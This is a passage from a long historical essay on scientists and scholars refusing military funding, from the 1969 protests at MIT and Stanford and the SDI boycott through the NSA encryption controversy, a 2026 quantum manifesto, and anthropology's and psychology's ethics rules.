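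In October 1969 MIT's governing board decided to accept no new contracts for weapons, though MIT could still work on technology with defense applications. The faculty then voted, by more than 95 percent, to keep both of MIT's defense laboratories provisionally, on condition that they look for money for civilian research. The Harvard Crimson reported these terms in *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, did not object to research on urban problems but doubted that anyone would pay for it. In May 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit company on July 1, 1973. The company, now called Draper, says it still works for the Navy.

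MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, even though an MIT vice president, Jack Ruina, had confirmed that people there were working on the anti-ballistic missile system the 50 professors had condemned. The Defense Department had set up the laboratory to develop an air defense system and expected the work to take five years. Seventy years later, the laboratory was still working on national security, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021). MIT had refused to design weapons for deployment, but it went on taking defense money for other research.

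Stanford's faculty, acting through the academic senate, in effect banned classified research from campus in April 1969. Students occupied one of the university's electronics laboratory buildings for nine days that month. The laboratories did classified work for the armed services and had run a study of electronic surveillance for the CIA for eight years. Leslie (1993) writes in *The Cold War and American Science* that the ban disqualified about $2 million in contracts. Twenty-five employees then left for the Stanford Research Institute, taking $800,000 in contracts with them. The trustees had already decided to sell the institute, and they attached no conditions about weapons research.

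The ban had little effect on Stanford's other defense money. The university held $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969, and the group that searched its files in February 1971 counted $14.1 million. The two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts, but the difference is close to the value of the classified work.

### The pledge against Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on weapons that would shoot down missiles in flight, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars.

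In the spring of 1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and organizers merged the campaigns into one pledge. In the version that the American Physical Society reproduces, signers called the program "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that taking part would lend their universities' names to research of "dubious scientific validity" just when officials wanted prestigious institutions involved to impress Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same.

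The promise covered only SDI and was deliberately public. *Interface with the Public*, the American Physical Society's discussion of the case, notes that scientists who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so quietly.

The campaign grew quickly, and by October 1985 organizers had signatures from more than 40 campuses. At 12 of them, a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). A third of Harvard's physicists had signed. At Princeton, 75 percent of the physics faculty and 60 percent of the mathematics faculty had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Harvard and Princeton physicists presumably had similar access to civilian grants, so the gap may have depended on who was campaigning at each university.

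In May 1986 the organizers announced 6,500 signatures, from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The signers included majorities in 59 physics departments and 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped run the campaign, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*).

Signatures don't show what people who didn't sign thought, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that the physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, by 54 to 29 percent, and that opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. But pluralities approved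 of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. The physicists also favored basic laboratory research on SDI, by 77 to 21 percent, though this was the kind of work the pledge asked professors to refuse.

Politics alone doesn't explain these answers. While 28 percent called themselves Republicans, 47 percent approved of Reagan's overall performance, so many physicists who approved of the president must have disliked this program. The poll's sponsor had an interest in the result, but the poll used a random sample and a professional pollster, which makes it much more reliable than the other poll of the time. For that poll, a retired Harvard physicist wrote to 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences, told them SDI was "doomed to failure", and asked what they thought. Of the 530 who replied, 461 were against it and 20 in favor.

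### David Parnas and the software

Computer scientists had their own reason to doubt SDI. A missile shield would need software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the program on this problem in 1985. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. Parnas resigned that June and sent eight short essays explaining why.

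*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from a difference between software and other machines. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or the signal causes a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software has a vast number of possible states, and one wrong instruction can cause a failure that tests of nearby cases never reveal. Programmers make large systems reliable by using them and fixing what breaks. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

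SDI's programmers could not do this. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test. The enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack, and would destroy parts of the network in unpredictable ways. The battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good grounds to trust it.

Parnas also considered proving mathematically that the program was correct. In 1985 the longest programs he had seen proved were well under 500 lines. Programmers have since proved far longer ones, but his second objection doesn't depend on length. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification without knowing what the enemy would do.

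Other experts disagreed with Parnas. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out checking the most complex programs. The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software was feasible. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s by computer scientists worried about the role of computers in nuclear war, took Parnas's side. In its newsletter, Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* covered a fall 1985 debate at MIT among four prominent computer scientists.

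Parnas's objection carried weight partly because he didn't oppose the military. He wrote that he had never objected to defense-sponsored research and had done plenty of it, which also made it harder to dismiss his objection as political.

Some colleagues told Parnas that they knew the software could not be built but that the project should continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to take the public's money on those terms. He also doubted that the research would be good, because he thought most of the Defense Department officials who chose software projects were neither successful researchers nor experienced system builders and could not judge what they were buying. The founders of AI described ARPA's patronage in the 1960s more favorably, though Parnas was writing about the department's applied software research rather than ARPA's early grants.

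### Did the boycott hurt the program?

SDI officials said the boycott did not hurt the program. James Ionson, its chief scientist, said the "vast majority" of signers worked in fields irrelevant to it. The division that paid for university research had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 percent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). The officials had an interest in playing down the boycott. But if the figure is roughly right, nine out of ten applicants could have withdrawn and the division would still have had enough proposals to spend its money, though perhaps not the ones it wanted.

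The organizers wanted to influence Congress more than to deprive SDI of researchers. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but it had already done so in the 1985 budget, before the pledge existed, so the boycott can't be the only reason. The government never built the shield Reagan described.

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an SDI official, also doubted that many engineers had signed. He noted that very little SDI research was basic, so the program depended less on university physicists than on companies and weapons laboratories. Organizers could therefore win over most of the country's best physics departments without reaching most of the people working on SDI.

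Supporters of the program organized too, though on a smaller scale. By the spring of 1986, about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, had joined a group chaired by Frederick Seitz, a physicist at Rockefeller University. Jack Ruina, a former MIT vice president, made a different criticism in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but urged caution about pressing colleagues to refuse the money. The pledge was voluntary, but a graduate student in a department where most of the professors had signed might have hesitated to apply for SDI money.

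Rebecca Slayton argues in *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, that the scientists challenged the ties between universities and the military while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. The signers objected as technical experts, which let them oppose a president's weapons program without opposing the Defense Department.

### The mathematicians' vote

In early 1986 a group of mathematicians, including past and present officers of the American Mathematical Society, wrote two resolutions for their professional society. In one they refused involvement in Star Wars research. In the other they expressed concern about the growing military role in their funding and asked for efforts to increase the civilian share. More than 400 people co-sponsored them, according to Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*.

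The best-known member of the group was William Thurston, a Princeton geometer who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He wrote the group's opening article in *Military funding in mathematics* (Thurston, 1987) for colleagues concerned about the increase in military funding. Their worry about who was coming to fund the whole discipline resembled Paul Forman's argument about physics, published the same year. Neither resolution called for an end to military funding.

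The American Mathematical Society's science policy committee proposed a statement that the society "does not obstruct or discourage" members from joining any federally funded program, while acknowledging that many scientists lacked confidence in the scientific integrity of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) (American Mathematical Society, *January 1987 Council Minutes*, 1987). After a heated meeting in January 1987, the society agreed to put five motions to its 20,000 members. Members would stay free to take SDI money whatever the result (Shulman, *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds*).

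About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted in early 1988, nearly twice as many as usually voted for its officers. The first resolution, refusing to lend SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy", passed with 57 percent, and the members also voted against military funding of their discipline (Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*). The 57 percent was about 4,000 people, or a fifth of the membership. They asked their society to take a position and lobby for civilian money, which did not require any of them to give up a grant.

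In 1991 the society's council was still asking its executive director to report on how the staff had carried out the vote. Mathematicians have continued to take defense money, which still made up a share of their funding in 2024.

The French mathematician Roger Godement objected more broadly to scientists working on weapons. He made his argument in *Science, technology, arms*, a long essay at the end of an analysis textbook. Much of it is about how young scientists are drawn into this work, a process he compared to "the corruption of a minor". His main example is Herbert York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory at about 30. York later said he had joined the hydrogen bomb project partly because the physicists he most admired were on it. In 1949 a committee of eminent scientists had advised against building the bomb, largely on ethical grounds, but their report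 was secret, and York did not read it until 1974.

Secrecy of this kind may partly explain the form that physicists' open refusal took in 1985. Reagan had announced SDI on television, and physicists could calculate for themselves whether lasers in space would stop a missile. A young physicist deciding whether to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 could not assess the project that way.

### Mathematicians and the National Security Agency

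The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and breaks codes, is part of the Defense Department. It has long described itself as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and has given research grants to university mathematicians. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about its mass surveillance.

One of Snowden's disclosures concerned mathematics directly. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. In 2006 the government approved a method of generating them that used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation that number theorists study. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking the two points could observe a little of the output and predict the rest. The NSA had supplied the points. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on the documents,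 that the agency had planted the weakness.

Alexander Beilinson, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, then asked the American Mathematical Society to cut all its ties with the agency. In a letter to the society's *Notices*, he wrote that working for the agency should become socially unacceptable, as working for the KGB had been for many people in the Soviet Union of his youth. Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh raised the same question about GCHQ, the agency's British equivalent. The *Notices* ran a series of articles for and against. In one from 2015, Michael Wertheimer, who had been the agency's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop the flawed method "regrettable" but did not admit that anyone had designed the method as a back door.

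Beilinson's proposal went further than the 1988 resolutions because he wanted mathematicians to refuse the National Security Agency entirely, as a funder and as an employer. The Snowden disclosures had given them a reason that Star Wars had not, since the agency had apparently used mathematics to make everyone's communications less safe. But the American Mathematical Society kept its ties to the agency, and the argument did not lead to a mass withdrawal. Mathematicians who wanted to work as codebreakers also had few other employers.

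### The quantum scientists' manifesto

The newest protest comes from physicists who work on quantum technology, which might give armed forces unbreakable communications, navigation without satellites and better sensors for drones. The protest began at a workshop in Benasque, Spain, in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 the group published a manifesto under the name Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026).

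Its members reject the use of their research for war, surveillance or control of populations, and they oppose military funding of research in general. They want a public database of all projects at public universities funded by military or defense agencies. They also argue that universities find it very hard to give up this money once they rely on it, and cite the United States as an example.

About 50 people signed the first version of a manifesto opposing the militarization of quantum research. Nearly all worked in Europe, with one in Brazil and one in India. They included the physicist and popular author Carlo Rovelli. By mid-February the manifesto had more than 250 signatures (Banks, 2026, *Quantum scientists release 'manifesto' opposing the militarization of quantum research*). Marco Cattaneo of the University of Helsinki, one of the organizers, told Banks that the group knows it can't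 stop military uses completely. He would like public universities to exclude them, as some German universities try to do with civil clauses, and public institutions to abolish classified quantum research.

The signers object to a much wider range of work than the SDI boycotters did, but unlike the boycotters, they do not pledge to refuse money. They welcome colleagues whose research the military supports, since many researchers have "very limited options" for funding. The boycotters said that a missile shield would not work, but the quantum scientists fear that military sensors and codes will work well and that future governments will misuse them.

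The boycott drew 6,500 signatures within about a year, far more than the manifesto, perhaps partly because it opposed only a particular shield. A physicist who supported the Trident submarine could sign it, but could not sign a statement against military research as such. The comparison is crude because quantum technology is a small field and the manifesto is only months old.

### What did the refusers give up?

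| Episode | What people refused | Main objection | Defense money they already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1969 | New weapons contracts | Vietnam and nuclear weapons | The Instrumentation Laboratory left MIT and kept its Navy work |
| Stanford, 1969 | Classified research | Secrecy and Vietnam | About $2 million in contracts, part of which moved |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | One program | Unworkable and dangerous | Not affected |
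| Mathematicians' vote, 1988 | Support for SDI | Scientifically unsound | Not affected |
| Beilinson's proposal, 2013 | One agency | Surveillance and weakened encryption | No general withdrawal |
| Quantum manifesto, 2026 | Military uses and funding | War and repression | No promise to return any |

MIT and Stanford were the only places where people lost defense money they already had, and most of those people had not demanded the change. Stanford's academic senate drew its members from the whole university, but its ban affected the electronics laboratories, where many researchers talked of leaving. When the Stanford Research Institute polled its employees, few wanted any limits on their contracts.

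Scientists in industry and government laboratories had more to lose, and their demands were more modest. In 1986 Philip Anderson and about a dozen others, including the programmer Kenneth Thompson, circulated a letter at these laboratories urging Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not ask anyone to refuse the money, because staff at such laboratories rarely choose their funders. Physics Today noted that for some of them, signing a pledge would have been close to promising to resign. Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Defense Department, faced a similar difficulty.

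Professors who signed the pledge did run some risk. At a Senate hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, the nominee to run the Defense Department's research, said he didn't want the department's money to go to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". If officials had acted on this, a signer could have lost a Navy grant that had nothing to do with missiles.

Parnas resigned from one panel over a technical problem and expected to lose all his contracts at once. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he told an interviewer that, to his surprise, this had not happened. But within two years of resigning he was refusing funding from the American military, which he no longer considered a force for security in the world. He would still consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada safer, and did not rule out helping to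 build weapons.

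## Why did anthropology turn against security money?

Anthropologists have mainly worried about the people they study, whereas most of the physicists who boycotted Star Wars objected to a weapon they thought would not work. An anthropologist may live in a village for a year or more and learn who leads it, who is related to whom and who hates whom. If that information reaches an army, villagers may die, and people elsewhere may stop talking to anthropologists. When Franz Boas made this argument in 1919, his colleagues punished him, and American anthropologists did not turn it into a rule until the Vietnam War.

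### Boas and the four spies

Boas taught at Columbia University and trained many of the leading American anthropologists. He had opposed American entry into the First World War in letters to newspapers, according to *Franz Boas* (University of Nebraska Press, 2022). On December 20, 1919, *The Nation* published his letter "Scientists as Spies". He accused at least four anthropologists, without naming them, of working as government agents while telling foreign governments that they had come to do research. Baker's *The Censure of Franz Boas* (1995) reproduces passages in which Boas allowed that soldiers live by a different code but called a scientist's life "the service of truth". He also predicted that every nation would come to distrust visiting researchers, including the honest ones.

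Ten days later the governing council of the American Anthropological Association censured Boas. He lost his seat on the council and came under pressure to resign from the National Research Council. Three of the four men he had accused voted for the censure, according to *Anthropologists as Spies*, a 2000 article in The Nation that draws on FBI files. The fourth, John Mason, later wrote to Boas to apologize and explained that he had spied out of patriotic duty. The files confirm that one of the others, the Harvard archaeologist Samuel Lothrop, had worked for Naval Intelligence.

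Some of Boas's opponents had other motives. Archaeologists at Harvard and government anthropologists in Washington resented the control that Boas and his former students had over the association, and supporters of eugenics disliked his work against racism. But the council also worried that publicity about spies would make fieldwork harder for everyone else, while Boas thought the spying itself would close countries to researchers. Both fears were reasonable, so a profession that cares about access may ban spying or keep quiet about it.

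The anthropologists kept quiet in 1919, and the affair led to no new rules. The association's members did not withdraw the censure until 2005, in a resolution titled *Uncensoring Franz Boas*. Lothrop spied again in the Second World War, this time for the FBI in Peru, where he pretended to be excavating. He worried that someone would ask "why an archaeologist spends most of his time in towns asking questions".

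### Serving in the Second World War

About half of American anthropologists contributed to the war effort, and dozens of prominent ones worked for the Office of Strategic Services (the wartime spy agency), for Army or Navy intelligence, or for the government's propaganda office. Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict, two of Boas's best-known students, were among those who helped. Unlike Lothrop, most of these anthropologists did not use fieldwork as a cover. The Army also had social scientists at 55 universities teach thousands of officers how to run military governments in foreign countries, according to the Social Science Research Council essay *'Operations other than War'*.

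Few anthropologists seem to have objected at the time. Nazi racism went against nearly everything Boas had taught them, and they wanted to help defeat it. Their service shows that the 1919 scandal had left no lasting reluctance, and that a professional duty to the people they studied did not by itself keep anthropologists away from the military.

The cooperation continued after the war. In the early 1950s the association's board secretly agreed to let the CIA compile a directory of members, listing the regions and languages each knew. The agency kept a copy for its own use.

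### Project Camelot

In the mid-1960s the Army hired American University in Washington, D.C., to study the social conditions that lead to civil war and what a government could do about them. The study, called Project Camelot, had a budget of about $4 million, according to *Secret Role for Scientists Is Deplored*, a newspaper report from the time. In 1965 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung revealed the Army's part in it. Chileans protested, and the Defense Department canceled the project.

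Many research projects in Chile that had nothing to do with the Army then had to suspend their work, which is the best evidence for Boas's prediction. James Hill, an anthropologist who served on the association's ethics committee, writes that later writers found the charges against Camelot greatly exaggerated (Hill, in *The Committee on Ethics*). Camelot was not classified, and some scholars now consider the story of undercover anthropologists in Chile a myth. But researchers lost access to the country because Chileans believed the charges, whether or not they were true.

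The association asked Ralph Beals, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to investigate. Beals thought it was proper for the government to hire anthropologists to provide information about other cultures, as long as everyone knew who was paying. He objected to secrecy and warned that foreign countries would restrict fieldwork if anthropologists acted as intelligence agents, knowingly or not.

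His report led to the discipline's first statement on research ethics, which the association's senior members adopted in 1967. They told universities not to lend themselves to clandestine activities, and to avoid contracts in anthropology that had nothing to do with their normal teaching, research and public service. They made an exception for wars declared by Congress, which would have covered the Second World War but not Vietnam.

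### The Thailand papers

In March 1970 an antiwar student group gave documents to Eric Wolf, the chairman of the association's new ethics committee, and Joseph Jorgensen, one of its members. Someone had copied the documents without permission from the files of an anthropologist in California. They showed that social scientists were advising the American and Thai governments on how to stop a communist insurgency in Thailand.

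Several of the documents concerned a project that ARPA had funded with more than $1 million. The contractor, the American Institutes for Research, proposed to test which aid programs made villagers loyal to the government. The proposal discussed offering food in exchange for services. Wolf and Jorgensen quote it as suggesting that if such offers had little effect, planners could probably strengthen them "by burning the crops". The contractor also hoped to apply its findings to poor communities in the United States.

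Other documents concerned a council of academic experts on Thailand that advised the Agency for International Development, the U.S. government's civilian foreign aid agency. The agency's money was not defense money, but about three quarters of its effort in Thailand went to counterinsurgency, and its largest project there supported the police.

The accused anthropologists said that none of their research was secret and that they had been trying to steer officials toward policies that would help the villages. Neither Wolf and Jorgensen nor the papers they quote show that any villager was harmed because of an anthropologist's report. Wolf and Jorgensen nevertheless warned that large counterinsurgency programs were using anthropologists in ways that threatened future research in Southeast Asia. The association's board reprimanded them for exceeding the committee's powers, and they resigned.

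The board then asked Margaret Mead to lead an inquiry. Her committee read 6,000 pages of documents and concluded that secret intelligence work among Thai people had very likely taken place. But it said no civilian member of the association had broken the 1967 rules in Thailand, and it criticized the accusers for denying their colleagues a fair hearing. At the 1971 annual meeting, members overwhelmingly rejected the report as a whitewash.

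The code the association adopted that year was much stricter than the 1967 statement. It said members should accept "no secret research, no secret reports or debriefings of any kind". But an anthropologist could still take defense money, such as a Navy grant, if the sponsor was public and the results were open.

The rule was also hard to enforce. The association does not license anthropologists, and it feared lawsuits. Writing some years later, Hill knew of only one member it had definitively punished, Boas.

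Hill thought that the ethical questions about government money would probably not have surfaced if the Vietnam War had been more popular. Later events support him. In 1984, long after the war, the association weakened its code, and by 1990 members merely had no obligation to report to government officials unless they had agreed to in their terms of employment. During the Gulf War in 1991, proposals that anthropologists help the allied forces met little opposition.

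Members' politics are only part of the explanation, though. Anthropologists voted for looser rules because more of them were working for companies and government agencies, not because they had come to like the Reagan administration. Clients in those jobs often want to keep reports confidential, so a ban on secret research would have made the work difficult.

### Social scientists in combat units

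In 2007 the Army began sending small teams that included social scientists to live and work with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The program, the Human Terrain System, was supposed to help commanders understand local people. Team members interviewed villagers about their needs and disputes. Many wore military uniforms, and some carried weapons.

In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association disapproved of the Army's Human Terrain System, which placed social scientists with combat units. The board argued that villagers might be unable to tell a researcher from a soldier, and that people questioned by someone who arrives with an armed patrol can hardly refuse freely. Researchers' duties to their unit could conflict with their duties to the people they interviewed, and commanders might use the answers to choose targets. People in other countries might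 also conclude that any American anthropologist worked for the Army.

The association had set up a commission, which studied the program for longer and reported in 2009. The commission concluded that research directed by a military mission, in a war zone and without outside review, was no longer a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology. It did not reject all work with the military, and it distinguished the teams from other jobs, such as teaching at a military academy.

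Three social scientists in the Army's Human Terrain System died. Bombs killed Michael Bhatia in Afghanistan and Nicole Suveges in Iraq in 2008, and Paula Loyd died in January 2009, two months after an Afghan man she was interviewing set her on fire. Bhatia and Suveges were political scientists. Few of the program's employees were anthropologists, so the discipline's objection may have kept some away, but the teams could operate without them. The Army ended the program in 2014.

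The association revised its code again in 2012. The principle *Be Open and Honest Regarding Your Work* (2012) treats research as ethically problematic if the sponsor divides it up so that the anthropologist can't know its full purpose. The anthropologist then can't tell the people being studied what they are agreeing to.

### The argument from trust

These episodes contain one argument with several steps, and the evidence for some steps is better than for others.

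First, people tell anthropologists things because they expect no harm to come of it. Someone who would not tell a policeman about a neighbor's loyalties may tell a foreigner who has lived next door for months. Few people dispute that this is true of most long fieldwork.

Second, such information could get people killed. In a counterinsurgency, a list of families and their loyalties could help soldiers find enemies who live among civilians. Anthropologists can't control how a report is used after they hand it over. This danger is plausible, but the published accounts of Camelot and Thailand don't document a death that resulted from an anthropologist's research. Secrecy may be one reason, since neither the researcher nor the village would necessarily learn how an army had chosen a target.

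Third, one researcher's link to an army affects other researchers. The suspended projects in Chile are good evidence. In 2008, the Defense Department launched Minerva, a program to fund social science. Afterward, Maximilian Forte, an anthropologist working in the Caribbean, said the people he studied worried that he was "some kind of intelligence agent", although he had criticized the program and taken no money from it. One report isn't enough to tell how common the problem was.

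The third step is that defense money becomes a collective problem for anthropologists. An anthropologist who works for an army may endanger colleagues or cause them to lose access, whereas a computer scientist who takes a Navy grant doesn't stop Benjamin Kuipers from doing his research without one. Anthropologists therefore have a reason to want a rule for the whole profession instead of leaving the decision to each member's conscience.

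However, the argument's strength depends on the work being funded. It is strongest against secret work and work with combat units. It is much weaker against an open grant to study old documents, and weaker still against archaeology, if the archaeologist is actually excavating.

### Minerva and the National Science Foundation

Defense Secretary Robert Gates designed Minerva to avoid the mistakes of Camelot. In 2008 he promised "complete openness", with no classified research and no restrictions on publishing, and said he wanted diverse views, including criticism of the department. The program usually spent $20 million to $22 million a year on university research into topics such as terrorism, political violence and alliances.

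Setha Low, president of the American Anthropological Association, wrote to the White House budget office to ask that a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation, which had long experience with peer review, run Minerva. The association did not ask its members to boycott the program. The Defense Department partly agreed to Low's request. It ran a joint competition with the National Science Foundation that funded 18 grants in 2010, but the two agencies then ended the arrangement because they handled grants so differently, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020).

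The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a leading critic, had called the arrangement a "cosmetic makeover" in an essay for the SSRC. The Defense Department would choose some of the reviewers, grantees would have to attend meetings with its officials, and most of the money would not pass through the foundation. Gusterson compared Minerva to tobacco companies paying for research on smoking. Even if a company never interfered, he argued, scientists who disliked it or had other sources of money would not apply, leaving weaker researchers and people who sympathized with the company.

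The National Academies' evaluation allows a partial test of this prediction. Grantees reported 138 articles in journals with citation rankings, 63 of them in journals ranked in the top tenth of their fields. That counts against the idea that only weak researchers would apply. These figures don't show whether critics of the military stayed away, which was Gusterson's more important claim.

The same evaluation surveyed 76 grantees, and only 12 percent mentioned criticism from colleagues as a problem. But people who feared such criticism would have been less likely to apply for a grant, and so to appear in the survey.

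Anthropologists made little use of the Minerva program. Only four of the 138 articles were in journals of anthropology and cultural studies, compared with 53 in political science and international relations. The gap could reflect refusal, but it could also reflect Minerva's topics, which the evaluators note overlapped much less with anthropology than with political science. Nobody seems to know how many anthropologists had a suitable project and chose not to apply.

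The government eventually closed Minerva, but apparently not because of the anthropologists' objections. In 2020 the first Trump administration proposed ending the program's main source of money to spend more on weapons and readiness, but the program survived. In March 2025 the Defense Department announced it was scrapping its social science research, and ended 91 studies to save more than $30 million in the first year (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research*, 2025). The canceled projects included research on climate hazards in West Africa and on extremist language online. Evans, a philosopher who lost three defense-funded projects, including one for the Army on AI policy, confirms in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (2025) that the department shut Minerva entirely. The department has since given little public sign that it intends to revive the program.

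### The case for taking part

The strongest argument for working with the military is that armies will fight wars with or without anthropologists, and will kill fewer people if they understand the places where they fight. Gates said the department had made too many mistakes because it did not understand, or try to understand, the countries it dealt with. The sociologist Jessie Bernard, who took part in Camelot, had made a similar argument in the 1960s. She saw violence as a failure of strategy and thought social scientists could offer officers alternatives to it.

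Some soldiers agreed. In 2007 the commander of an American brigade in Afghanistan told the New York Times that his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since its Human Terrain team arrived. But he was comparing one unit before and after, and many other things could have changed. Neither side has good evidence on whether the teams saved lives.

A related argument is that when anthropologists refuse to work with security agencies, the agencies get their advice from people who know less. The proposal that mentioned burning crops seems to have been written by people who saw villagers as laboratory subjects, and an expert on Thailand might have explained why the idea was monstrous and would fail. The accused anthropologists said this was why they had stayed in contact with the agencies.

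This defense is weak because advisers can adopt the aims of the people they advise. The academic council on Thailand described its basic task as making its work "as much as possible part of the operations" of the American aid mission. It had also given up claiming to represent scholars of Thailand. An adviser in that position can suggest a kinder way to carry out a policy but is badly placed to say that the policy is wrong. Still, Bernard remembered Camelot's researchers as quarrelsome rather than obedient, and papers from a 1965 conference support her account. Amitai Etzioni and Fredric Du Bow attacked another participant's model of economic development as conservative, according to SSRC's *The Minerva Controversy; a Cautionary Tale*.

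The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *Anthropology Patrons*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that private foundations such as Wenner-Gren and Templeton also pursue their own agendas, and most anthropologists accept their money without complaint. If anthropology can be trusted only when the funder has the right worldview, Hanson feared, "we are already lost", since anthropologists wouldn't notice if an earlier patron's bad worldview had shaped their beliefs.

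Hanson's argument is a good answer to Gusterson's comparison with tobacco. It also fits the finding in *'Operations other than War'* that Minerva's themes were hard to distinguish from those that civilian funders were already promoting. But it doesn't answer the argument from trust. A farmer in a war zone has good reason to care whether a visitor works for an army, but probably doesn't care what the Templeton Foundation thinks about religion.

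### Why political scientists reacted differently

Scandal alone does not seem to explain why disciplines refuse defense money. Camelot involved both sociology and political science, and the Stanford political scientist Gabriel Almond was one of its most prominent critics. Yet political science's defense share in 2024 was 13.8 percent, more than twice that of anthropology or sociology.

Most of that gap may come from one program, Minerva. About half of its grants went to political scientists, which suggests they received about $10 million a year, and universities reported only $17.1 million of defense money in political science in 2024. Without Minerva, political science's defense share might have been about 6 percent, close to the other two. The estimate is rough, because universities may have reported some of these grants under other fields and a few went abroad. But if it is roughly right,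 the gap exists mainly because the Defense Department wanted research on terrorism and alliances, and political scientists did that research.

The professional societies differed more clearly over Minerva. When the program was in danger in 2020, the executive director of the American Political Science Association praised it and called for more federal spending on such research (Redden, 2020, *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research*). The American Anthropological Association had questioned from the start whether the Pentagon should run Minerva.

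Having civilian money did not lead political scientists to refuse security money. The National Science Foundation was their largest single funder from 1965 to 2020, according to Moustafa's *Political Science as a Dependent Variable*. Political views don't explain much of the difference between anthropology and sociology either, since anthropologists and sociologists were almost equally likely to want immediate withdrawal from Vietnam in 1969. Political scientists were less opposed to the war.

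Gusterson told Redden that military funding creates a difficulty for anthropologists, who have to build trust in the field, but not for scholars who work with government data sets. The foundation's grants in political science went mainly to quantitative research of that kind. Gusterson's explanation fits each discipline's complaints. Almond, a political scientist, worried in response to Camelot that dependence on federal money of any sort would narrow what scholars studied. Anthropologists worried about Chileans and Thai villagers, and about being shut out of Chile and Thailand.

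The fit isn't perfect, because some political scientists interview people in war zones and face the same risks. Some also share the anthropologists' hostility to the Pentagon. Zackariah Mampilly, a political scientist at the City University of New York, thought Minerva had distorted research on political violence and wrote in 2020 that scholars "should have canceled Minerva ourselves".

The effects of scandal and professional identity are hard to separate. After Camelot, anthropology went through controversies over Thailand and the Human Terrain System, so its members had more scandals to remember than political scientists did. But those scandals happened partly because armies wanted anthropologists' knowledge of villages in places where the United States was fighting. Although the scandals explain when the association wrote its rules, the nature of fieldwork better explains why those rules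 were mostly about secrecy and war zones and never banned defense money itself.

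## Why did psychology ban a role in interrogations but keep the money?

Psychologists, like anthropologists, ended up with rules about what they may do for the military but none against taking its money. Anthropologists had quarreled over military work since 1919, while psychologists sought it out for most of the twentieth century. In 2015, investigators concluded that officials of the American Psychological Association had secretly worked with the Defense Department to keep the profession's ethics rules loose. Within weeks, the association barred its members from national security interrogations.

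### How psychologists gained standing through military work

In 1917 psychology was a small academic discipline, and the American Psychological Association had 336 members. On April 6, the day Congress declared war on Germany, its president, Robert Yerkes, called a meeting to discuss how psychologists could help. The Army went on to give intelligence tests to more than 1.7 million recruits to identify those unfit to serve and those who might make officers. Yerkes ran the program as an Army major. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), the lawyers' report that led to the ban, recounts this history. The association had more than 1,100 members within 15 years, though not all of that growth was due to the war.

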